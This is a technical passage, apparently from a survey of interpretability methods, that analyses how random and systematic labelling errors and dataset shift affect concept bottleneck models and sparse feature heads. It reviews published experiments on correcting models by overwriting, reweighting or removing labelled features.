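If each label has a 0.9 probability of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all the labels for a class are right is 0.9⁵ = 59% with five features and 0.9³⁰ = 4% with thirty. Labelling mistakes often cluster, since a model that gets one term in a specialised field wrong is likely to get related terms wrong too. Lists without mistakes are therefore more common than these figures suggest, but a list with one mistake is more likely to contain several.

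Sparsity therefore leaves fewer labels to check, but it can put more weight on each. The next table compares the 25-feature head with one that puts the same total weight on five features.

| | 25 features, weight 0.2 | 5 features, weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all labels are right | 7% | 59% |
| Score error if one feature is wrong by 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Typical error, independent errors of 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
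| Typical error, fully shared errors of 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A list of five labels is more likely to be free of mistakes than a list of twenty-five, but each mistake distorts the explanation five times as much, and independent errors have less chance to cancel. The better choice depends on whether anyone will check the labels. The shorter list takes much less work to check, but if nobody will check it, the longer one limits the damage from any single mistake.

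The fitting procedure may select features whose labels are less accurate than those of the whole pool, because it chooses features by how well they predict the class, not by whether their labels are accurate. To predict the class "cardinal", it would select a "red plumage" feature that actually detects cardinals over one that detects red feathers. This is an argument from how the method works, not a measured result, and the selected labels could be more accurate where true concepts are the best predictors. It is still a reason to test the features that the head selected instead of relying on a test of all the candidates.

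### Random and systematic errors in training labels

In a concept bottleneck model, many of these errors come from the labels used to train the concept layer. Whether the labeling mistakes follow a pattern matters more than what share of the labels is wrong.

Suppose a quarter of the training pictures fall into each of the four groups in the table below, and the backbone has one feature for water and one for blue backgrounds. A first labelling model makes random mistakes on 12.5% of all pictures. A second is right about everything except dry scenes with blue backgrounds, half of which it marks as water. It is also wrong on 12.5% of all pictures. A linear concept layer, fitted by least squares to each set of labels, gives these scores for "water":

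| Picture | True value | Score from random errors | Score from systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, blue background | 1 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| Water, other background | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Dry, blue background | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Dry, other background | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Random errors push the scores towards the middle but keep them in the right order, and the head can make up for this with a larger weight. With the systematic errors, every blue background adds 0.25 to the score, whether or not the picture contains water, and more training pictures would not fix this.

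Schmalwasser and colleagues derived a general condition for when wrong labels are harmless. Let δₖ(x) be the surrogate label for concept k on input x minus the true value, and let fⱼ(x) be deep feature j. Training on the surrogate labels gives the same concept layer as training on the true ones if

E[ δₖ(x) fⱼ(x) ] = 0 for every concept k and feature j

After training on the surrogate labels, the remaining differences between the layer's scores and those labels have no linear relation to any deep feature, because otherwise changing some weight would have reduced them. For the same layer to be the best fit to the true labels, its differences from the true labels must also have no linear relation to the features. The two sets of differences differ by δ, so δ must have no linear relation to the features either. The proof assumes a linear concept layer, possibly followed by a function such as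 a sigmoid, with a matching loss. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum without a penalty on the weights.

The condition holds if the labels are perfect, or if their errors are unrelated to anything the backbone represents. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that reports a boat whenever it detects a water texture. Its errors correlate with the backbone's water features, so the "boat" score ends up responding to water.

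Strictly speaking, randomly reversed labels also break the condition, because a mistake can only lower the label of a picture that contains water and raise the label of one that doesn't. The errors are therefore related to water itself. As the table shows, this relation only compresses the scores. Errors damage the label's meaning when they are related to something other than the concept.

Labelling models make systematic mistakes on ordinary photographs. *Symbal* (2026) introduces a tool that searches model-written captions for false statements that recur when a particular visual feature is present. The tool found several in ShareGPT4V, a set of captioned images commonly used to train vision-language models. According to the paper, a model trained on such captions is likely to learn the false association and make errors because of it. If that model later supplies concept labels, it could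 pass the association on to a concept layer.

### Concepts learned on other images

A concept layer with perfect labels can still fail if its training images differ from the images it is used on. The post-hoc models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues can fail this way when they learn "striped" from one dataset and apply it to another. This problem is usually called covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the meaning of the concept stays the same.

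Schmalwasser and colleagues applied a known result from learning theory to this case. It limits the concept error on the task to

task error ≤ error on the other images + ½D + Ω + λ

Here D measures how different the two sets of images are, Ω allows for the limited number of examples, and λ is the combined error of the best single concept layer for both sets. If the concept means the same thing in both, λ should be small. The researchers estimate D by training a classifier to tell from the deep features which set an image belongs to. If that classifier is wrong on a share ε of new images,

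D ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

D ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5), to 2, when it never errs, at which point the bound allows any error. Even with ε = 0.1, the term ½D is 0.8. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing candidate datasets than for guaranteeing a level of error. It is practical for this because computing D requires no concept labels for the task.

On synthetic images, the estimate of D had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual increase in concept error. When the researchers repeated the test with the bird photographs in CUB and the annotated images in Broden, pairing concepts such as "bill" and "beak", the correlation was above 0.85. In these tests, the examples with the concept came from one collection and the examples without it from the other. This imitates a task that has no concept annotations, but it also means a "beak" classifier could do well in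 training by recognising which collection a picture came from.

### Heads that are not refitted

A head fitted to faulty concept scores can hide the faults. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore added an oracle head, a final classifier that applies the correct rule from true concepts to classes and does not adapt to the model's scores. It takes the scores at face value, as a reader who trusts the labels would.

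This experiment used the same synthetic images as the paper's leakage experiment, from a dataset called Elements. The task was to identify a single object, such as a red striped square, among 36 classes, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.03. The backbone was trained on images of several objects and then kept fixed. The first four rows of the table use true concept labels and vary the training images, while the other four use images from the task and vary the labels. In one version, the image encoder DINOv3 replaced CLIP as the labelling model. The detector is Grounding DINO.

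| Source of the concepts | Fit to own training data | Concept accuracy on the task | Refitted head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually different images | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
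| CLIP labels | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 labels | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Detector labels | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The refitted heads were almost perfect in every case, so class accuracy did not reveal the label errors. The oracle heads ranged from perfect to barely better than guessing. With a quarter of the labels wrong at random, the oracle head still scored 0.98, as expected from the argument about random errors.

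The first column shows why agreement with the training labels is a poor check. The layer trained with random noise reproduced 75% of its training labels but was right about 98% of the true concepts. The layer trained on CLIP's labels reproduced 79% of them but was right about only 56% of the true concepts, because it had learned CLIP's mistakes.

Concept accuracy and the oracle head's score also sometimes differ. When all the objects in the training images shared the concept, concept accuracy was only 0.70 but the oracle head scored 0.99. The learned concept directions were nearly the same as those fitted to the task's true labels (cosine similarity 0.97), so the concept scores probably had the right meaning but the wrong zero point. This would not affect the oracle head if the shift were the same for all classes, because it would cancel when the head compares them.

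Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that the detector, by contrast, had difficulty finding most of the concepts in these pictures. A layer that gives low scores nearly everywhere can therefore be right 85% of the time and still provide almost no information for telling 36 classes apart. Comparing directions did not help for the models with surrogate or noisy labels. The cosine similarity was between 0.02 and 0.05 for all four, including the one trained with random noise, whose concepts were nearly all correct.

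These results probably exaggerate the weakness of the labelling models, which were trained on natural images but tested here on geometric shapes on white backgrounds. CLIP and the detector should do better on birds. The oracle head is also sensitive to the scale of the scores, so it could fail on scores that only needed rescaling as well as on scores that measured the wrong thing.

To check CUB for systematic errors, Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the three models' labels with human annotations for the first 50 attributes. All three models made errors that had statistically significant correlations with the backbone's features, while labels with 40% random noise showed no such pattern. This is evidence that systematic errors occur on real photographs, but the researchers report how much these errors lower an oracle head's accuracy only for the synthetic images.

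They also propose choosing among labelling models by the average correlation between label errors and deep features, where lower is better. On the synthetic images, the averages were 0.142 for the detector, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which favours the detector. The order is reversed with the oracle heads: 0.78 for DINOv3, 0.54 for CLIP and 0.04 for the detector. The averages are very close, and averaging over features does not distinguish errors that compress a score from errors that change its meaning. A low average correlation is therefore not enough to select a labelling model. Calculating it also requires true concept labels, and anyone who has those can measure precision and recall directly.

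### Noisy annotations on real photographs

Random errors can do great damage in practice, even though they are harmless in theory when there is enough data to average them out. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found this in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They used CUB and AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, and reversed each concept label with a probability between 0 and 40%. In the main experiments, they trained the concept network and the linear head independently.

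On CUB, class accuracy fell from 74.3% with clean labels to 57.7% at 10% noise, 50.3% at 20%, 23.3% at 30% and 4.0% at 40%. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% to 85.4%. A score for how well the network's internal representations match the true concepts fell from 84.3% to 58.4%. Class accuracy fell less on AwA2, from 86.5% to 82.3% at 20% noise and 41.9% at 40%. Corrupting only the class labels had little effect, and corrupting both kinds of label did almost the same damage as corrupting the concept labels alone.

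The contrast with the synthetic images has several likely causes. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained only a linear layer on a fixed backbone, whereas Park and colleagues trained the whole concept network, which can memorise individual wrong labels. CUB also has only 5,994 training images for 200 species. Noise affects rare concepts most: if 10% of those images contain a concept, flipping 40% of the labels leaves about 360 correct positive labels and 2,160 false ones, so only one in seven positive labels is right.

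The damage was uneven. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts met this definition. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% for these concepts, worse than guessing, and 98.6% for the others. The gap is not visible in the average of 85.4%. Some of it follows from the definition, which selects the concepts that lost the most accuracy, but much the same concepts were susceptible when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random noise.

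In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the clean model were all susceptible. For the Le Conte's sparrow, 40% noise left "grey back" with hardly any weight and gave large weights to irrelevant concepts. In the reader's error, aⱼ − gⱼ was largest for the concepts with the largest weights in the clean head. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions whose loss stays low when the network's weights change slightly, helped only a little. At 20% noise, it raised the accuracy of susceptible concepts from 66.5% to 70.3% and class accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%.

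The way the two stages are trained affects how visible the damage is. The table gives percentage accuracy at two noise levels.

| Dataset and training | Class, 10% noise | Class, 40% noise | Concepts, 10% noise | Concepts, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, independent | 57.7 | 4.0 | 93.8 | 85.4 |
| CUB, sequential | 66.6 | 6.1 | 93.8 | 85.4 |
| CUB, joint | 75.2 | 50.1 | 85.9 | 57.3 |
| AwA2, independent | 85.5 | 41.9 | 78.4 | 75.3 |
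| AwA2, sequential | 87.6 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 75.3 |
| AwA2, joint | 84.2 | 81.7 | 74.2 | 57.4 |

Mistakes in the concept scores show up as wrong classes with independent training, but joint training can hide them. On AwA2 with 40% noise, the joint model still identified 81.7% of the animals, although only 57.4% of its concept scores were right.

Park and colleagues also tested more structured noise. One version confined the errors to groups of related concepts, such as wing colours, and another reversed the labels of neighbouring concepts together. Both gave results similar to those for random noise, with slightly lower concept accuracy at 40%. But the errors did not depend on what the photograph showed, so they were not systematic like those of a model that mistakes blue backgrounds for water.

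A final test used labels closer to the surrogate labels that developers actually use. The researchers gave ChatGPT the CUB attributes and asked which ones apply to each species. Its answers agreed with the human annotations only 21.8% of the time, yet a model trained on them reached 68.5% class accuracy, compared with 50.3% for human labels with 20% random noise. A likely explanation is that every photograph of a species received the same list, so the network could learn to recognise the species and output its list, even if the list was false. Such a model would classify most birds correctly while predicting attributes they don't have.

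## Correcting a model through its feature labels

Someone who finds a fault in an explanation can try to correct the model by overwriting a feature's value on one input, changing the feature's weight, or editing the input. Each operation depends on the feature's label in a different way.

Overwriting a feature affects one prediction. In photograph C, the cardinal against a blue sky, the feature labelled "water" is on. A person who sees no water can set it to 0, which raises the score from −0.5 to 0.5, so the head accepts the photograph. This correction works even though the feature actually responds to blue backgrounds. In a photograph of a cardinal beside a grey lake, however, the feature would be off and the head would correctly accept the photograph with a score of 0.5. A person who sees the lake and sets "water" to 1 would lower the score to −0.5 and make the prediction wrong. Overwriting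 therefore relies on the head's weight being suitable for the named concept, as well as on the person judging the picture correctly.

The person also has to know which feature value means "absent". When Oikarinen and colleagues set the "a hat" feature to 0 for the picture of a strainer, they gave it its average value, which may differ from its usual value on pictures without hats.

Removing or reweighting a feature affects every prediction that uses it, so the label has to describe everything the feature responds to. If a designer changes the weight of −1.0 to zero so that water no longer counts against cardinals, the head stops penalising blue backgrounds but may still penalise lakes through another feature. If the removed feature also responds to something useful, such as the shape of a duck's bill, the head loses that information too.

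Editing the input leaves the model unchanged. A person adds or removes the thing named in the feature's label and checks whether the prediction changes. This also assumes that the label is right, but the edit tests that assumption.

### Zeroing a feature and changing the input

Setting a feature to zero inside the model and removing the named thing from the input are different experiments, though people often treat them as interchangeable. The next table shows the results of both experiments on photograph B, the cardinal with water in the picture, assuming that its background is blue and that the edits affect no other feature. It gives the score if the "water" feature detects water and if it detects blue backgrounds.

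| Change to photograph B | Score if the feature detects water | Score if it detects blue backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Set the feature to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Replace the lake with dry ground, keep the blue sky | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Keep the lake, turn lake and sky grey | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting the feature to zero gives the same result in both columns. The result shows that the head uses the feature and that the feature decided this prediction, but it would be the same even if the label were "loud music". The two edits to the photograph give different results in the two columns, so they can test whether the label is accurate.

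An edit can also change the prediction through features other than the one in question. The change in the score is

new score − old score = Σ wⱼ(a′ⱼ − aⱼ)

where a′ⱼ is the value of feature j after the edit. If the new dry ground happens to be reddish, "red plumage" may rise as well. The prediction alone would not reveal this, so the tester should record how much the "water" feature itself changed.

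### Descriptions that led to real faults

Wong and colleagues used descriptions of features to predict how a model would respond to altered inputs. In their toxicity experiment, adding "christianity" changed the sparse head's answer in 74.4% of cases, as they had predicted from its word clouds. The dense head classified 62.2% of the altered sentences as non-toxic, but this is not a rate of changed answers because it may already have classified some of them that way before the change.

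In the three examples that Wong and colleagues display, the toxicity score started at 0.51 or 0.52 and fell to between 0.45 and 0.49. The threshold is 0.5, so a small decrease was enough to change the answer. The 74.4% therefore measures how often the word changed the answer, not how much it changed the score. Still, the experiment found a fault without annotations of which comments mentioned which groups. Earlier researchers had needed such annotations to measure the bias in the model's predecessor.

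For sentiment, Wong and colleagues automated the search for a revealing edit. Each feature had one word cloud for words that raise its value and another for words that lower it. Their program looked for a word in the sentence that supported the predicted sentiment through one of the head's features, then replaced it with a random word from that feature's opposite cloud. For example, it changed "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis", which lowered the positive sentiment score from 0.73 to 0.34.

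Among sentences where the program could find a swap for both heads, these swaps changed the predicted sentiment in 73.1% of cases for the sparse head and 52.2% for the dense head. Almost any sentiment classifier should respond to "irritating" in place of "likable", so a changed prediction is weak evidence about a particular feature. The difference between the heads is more informative, because it suggests that the features' word clouds are a better guide to what changes the sparse head's predictions than to what changes the dense head's.

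For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues used descriptions that crowd workers had written for features shared by two classes. The workers had listed "water" as part of the surroundings for the class "snorkel", and "chainlink fence" for "ballplayer". The researchers blended water or fencing from online images into hand-marked regions of pictures from other classes. The sparse head then classified the pictures as snorkels or ballplayers, and in some cases the dense head did too. They say that such edits worked consistently, but they give examples rather than a success rate.

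These edits change the thing the label names, so they test the label more directly than zeroing would. But pictures of water are often blue, so adding water may also add a blue background. The snorkel experiment shows that the model depends on the surroundings, but not whether it responds to the water or the colour.

### Errors caused by a single feature

Wong and colleagues also traced misclassifications to individual features. For an image of class l that the model classified as p, they calculated for each feature

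γⱼ = (w_pⱼ − w_lⱼ) aⱼ

γ measures how much feature j favours the wrong class over the right one. Setting the feature with the highest γ to zero made the model choose the right class in over 30% of the sparse head's errors, according to the paper's main text. For the adversarially trained network in the follow-up study, the figure was 26%, or 5,673 images.

Zeroing showed that the feature was responsible for the error but not why it was active. The researchers showed crowd workers 1,330 of the misclassified images without the true or predicted class. Each image appeared with two synthetic feature visualisations, one for the feature that most favoured the right class and one for either the responsible feature or a random one. Workers said that the responsible feature's pattern matched the image 70.7% of the time, against 16.6% for a random feature. They judged it the better match of the two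 60.1% of the time, against 10.6% for a random feature.

In most of these images, the feature had responded to something that people could also see. One error involved a feature whose pattern resembled the red tips of maracas, and the researchers suggest adding training pictures of maracas without red tips. The 70.7% does not measure label faithfulness, because the workers saw pictures rather than words. In the remaining cases, roughly three in ten, the workers did not see the pattern in the image, and a description based on the visualisation would probably have been a poor guide to what went wrong.

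The model tended to confuse two classes more often when they shared more features in the sparse head. For example, it confused piers and suspension bridges in 16% of cases in one direction and 24% in the other. Someone investigating such errors could start with the few features that both classes use.

These experiments suggest that imperfect labels are useful for finding faults. A label has to suggest an experiment, and the model's response then shows whether there is a fault. If the label is wrong, the edit will usually fail and the tester loses some time. If it is roughly right, as "water" may be for the snorkel, the edit can reveal a real weakness before anyone knows its exact cause. A wrong label is more harmful when correcting a model, because the designer may change the wrong part and believe the fault is gone.

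### Overwriting concepts after faulty training

Overwriting works best if the head learned its weights from accurate concept values. Park and colleagues tested overwriting on the CUB models they had trained with randomly reversed concept labels. They replaced the models' concept scores with the correct values and measured the percentage of birds the models then classified correctly, which the table shows.

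| Concept labels reversed in training | No correction | Every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3 | 99.8 |
| 10% | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 95.7 |
| 30% | 23.3 | 89.4 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 53.1 |

Once every concept is corrected, the remaining errors come from the head. At 40% noise, the fully corrected model was still less accurate than the clean model without any corrections. Correcting the most uncertain or most influential concepts first did not remove the problem.

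The 99.8% figure probably overstates what corrections can achieve elsewhere. If the correct values are the species-level majority votes that Koh and colleagues introduced, all photographs of a species have the same list of concepts, and supplying the whole list is almost the same as supplying the species name.

Park and colleagues also deliberately entered wrong values to imitate expert mistakes. A few wrong values reduced the clean model's accuracy only slightly, but they reduced the noisy models' accuracy much more. The researchers recommend correcting the concepts with the most uncertain predictions first, because the concepts most affected by noise also tended to be uncertain. This may not help with systematic errors. For example, a concept layer that has learned to treat blue backgrounds as water could predict water with high confidence in every picture of a blue sky.

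Leakage creates another difficulty, because a correction can lower accuracy even when the person makes no mistake. Suppose a "red plumage" score is usually 0.9 for cardinals and 0.7 for summer tanagers, and the head uses the difference to tell them apart. A person looking at a tanager sees red plumage and changes the score from 0.7 to 1. This is correct for the named concept, but it moves the head's prediction toward cardinal.

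### Editing weights in a label-free model

Oikarinen and colleagues corrected their ImageNet model by changing weights in the head. They looked for misclassified images on which the active concepts seemed right, which made the weights the likely cause of the error. This diagnosis already depends on the labels, because if "water" is active for a picture with a lake, the value looks correct even if the feature is responding to the blue background.

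They then chose a concept that was highly active on the image and relevant to the true class but not to the predicted one. In one case, the model had classified a hamper as a shopping basket. Hampers are more often woven, so the researchers chose "made of rope or string". They raised its weight for "hamper" and lowered its weight for "shopping basket" by the same amount:

Δw = (g + m) / 2v

Here g is the predicted class's lead over the true class, m is the lead the true class should have after the edit, and v is the concept's value on the image. The 2 appears because the edit changes both classes' scores. Oikarinen and colleagues typically chose m between 0.2 and 2.

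Suppose g is 0.6 and m is 0.3. If the concept has a value of 3 on the image, Δw is 0.15. If its value is 0.5, Δw is 0.9, about as large as the largest weights in this model. A highly active concept therefore needs a smaller edit, which affects other images less. But even the smaller edit makes hampers that are not woven harder to recognise. With Δw = 0.15, a hamper whose value for "made of rope or string" is −1 loses 0.3 relative to "shopping basket".

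In a quick exploration, the researchers found five beneficial edits, which changed ten weights. Together they corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 others wrong, raising overall accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The affected classes have 500 validation images, so accuracy on those classes rose by 4.2 percentage points. Because the researchers selected edits that helped, the gain could be smaller on new images. Oikarinen and colleagues advise checking each edit on validation data before applying it.

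### Removing latents judged irrelevant

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe SHIFT, a method in which a person removes sparse autoencoder latents that seem irrelevant to the task. They tested it on a classifier that read short professional biographies and had to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could learn gender instead of profession without making any training errors.

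The linear classifier used the internal features of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues took latents from several points in the model, estimated how much each affected the classifier's performance, and selected 67. For each one, they examined the texts that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability changed when they removed it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including latents that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero.

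The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives percentage accuracy for profession, for gender, and for profession in the group where the classifier did worst. A gender accuracy near 50% means the classifier's output reveals almost nothing about gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
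| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the latents eliminated most of the classifier's dependence on gender. Further training on the original biased data brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. The correction itself required no gender annotations, which were needed only to measure its effect.

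The judges' task was easier than naming the latents precisely. If one latent responded to "she", another to women's first names and a third to words about motherhood, a judge would still remove all three even if each had one of the others' labels. SHIFT can therefore succeed with labels that are too inaccurate to explain a single prediction.

Selecting latents by human judgement matched selecting them by gender labels on profession accuracy, and Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that the human judgements were highly informative. But each method removed 55 latents from the same set of 67, so at least 43 of the removed latents had to be the same. This overlap makes the match weaker evidence about individual judgements.

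Unlike an edit to a sparse linear head, SHIFT changes latents inside the network, where later layers can alter their effects. A latent with an accurate label may therefore have little influence on the output. In the CLIP autoencoder that Kulkarni and colleagues tested, about half of the latents with above-average interpretability had below-average steerability.

### Bias removal as a test of latents

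Researchers have automated SHIFT to compare autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human with a language model that judges whether latents are interpretable. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, so the comparison depended only partly on the model's judgments. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, uses no judge. It removes the latents that contribute most to a classifier for the unwanted attribute, such as gender, and measures how much the accuracy for the intended attribute improves.

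*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested this score on artificial data with known true features. A perfect autoencoder, whose latents were those features, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders when the test removed ten latents. When it removed 50 or more, better autoencoders tended to score worse. Chanin advises researchers not to use the score. The audit does not cover SHIFT with human judges, but it is a reason not to treat successful bias removal as evidence that each latent represents one concept or is correctly named.

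### An order of work for an edit

Someone about to edit the cardinal head could proceed as follows:

1. Confirm that the feature matters. Set "water" to zero on a representative set of photographs and count how many predictions change. If hardly any do, the fault is probably elsewhere.
2. Confirm the name by changing inputs. Add and remove water while keeping the background colour the same, then change the colour while keeping the water. Record the feature's value each time, as well as the prediction.
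3. Make the edit that the results support. If the feature detects blue backgrounds, it needs a new label, and removing it may still be sensible because the colour of the sky should not decide the species. If it responds to both blue backgrounds and something useful, retraining it is safer than removing it.
4. Measure the effect on cases where the original label and the feature disagree. These include dry scenes where "water" is on and lakes where it is off, with cardinals and other birds in both groups.

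Overall accuracy can hide the damage an edit does where a feature and its label disagree. Suppose they disagree on 50 of 1,000 test photographs. If an edit corrects ten predictions among the other 950 and breaks ten among the 50, overall accuracy stays the same, but accuracy on those 50 falls by 20 percentage points. The test photographs should also be new, because accuracy on the ones that prompted the edit will almost certainly improve.
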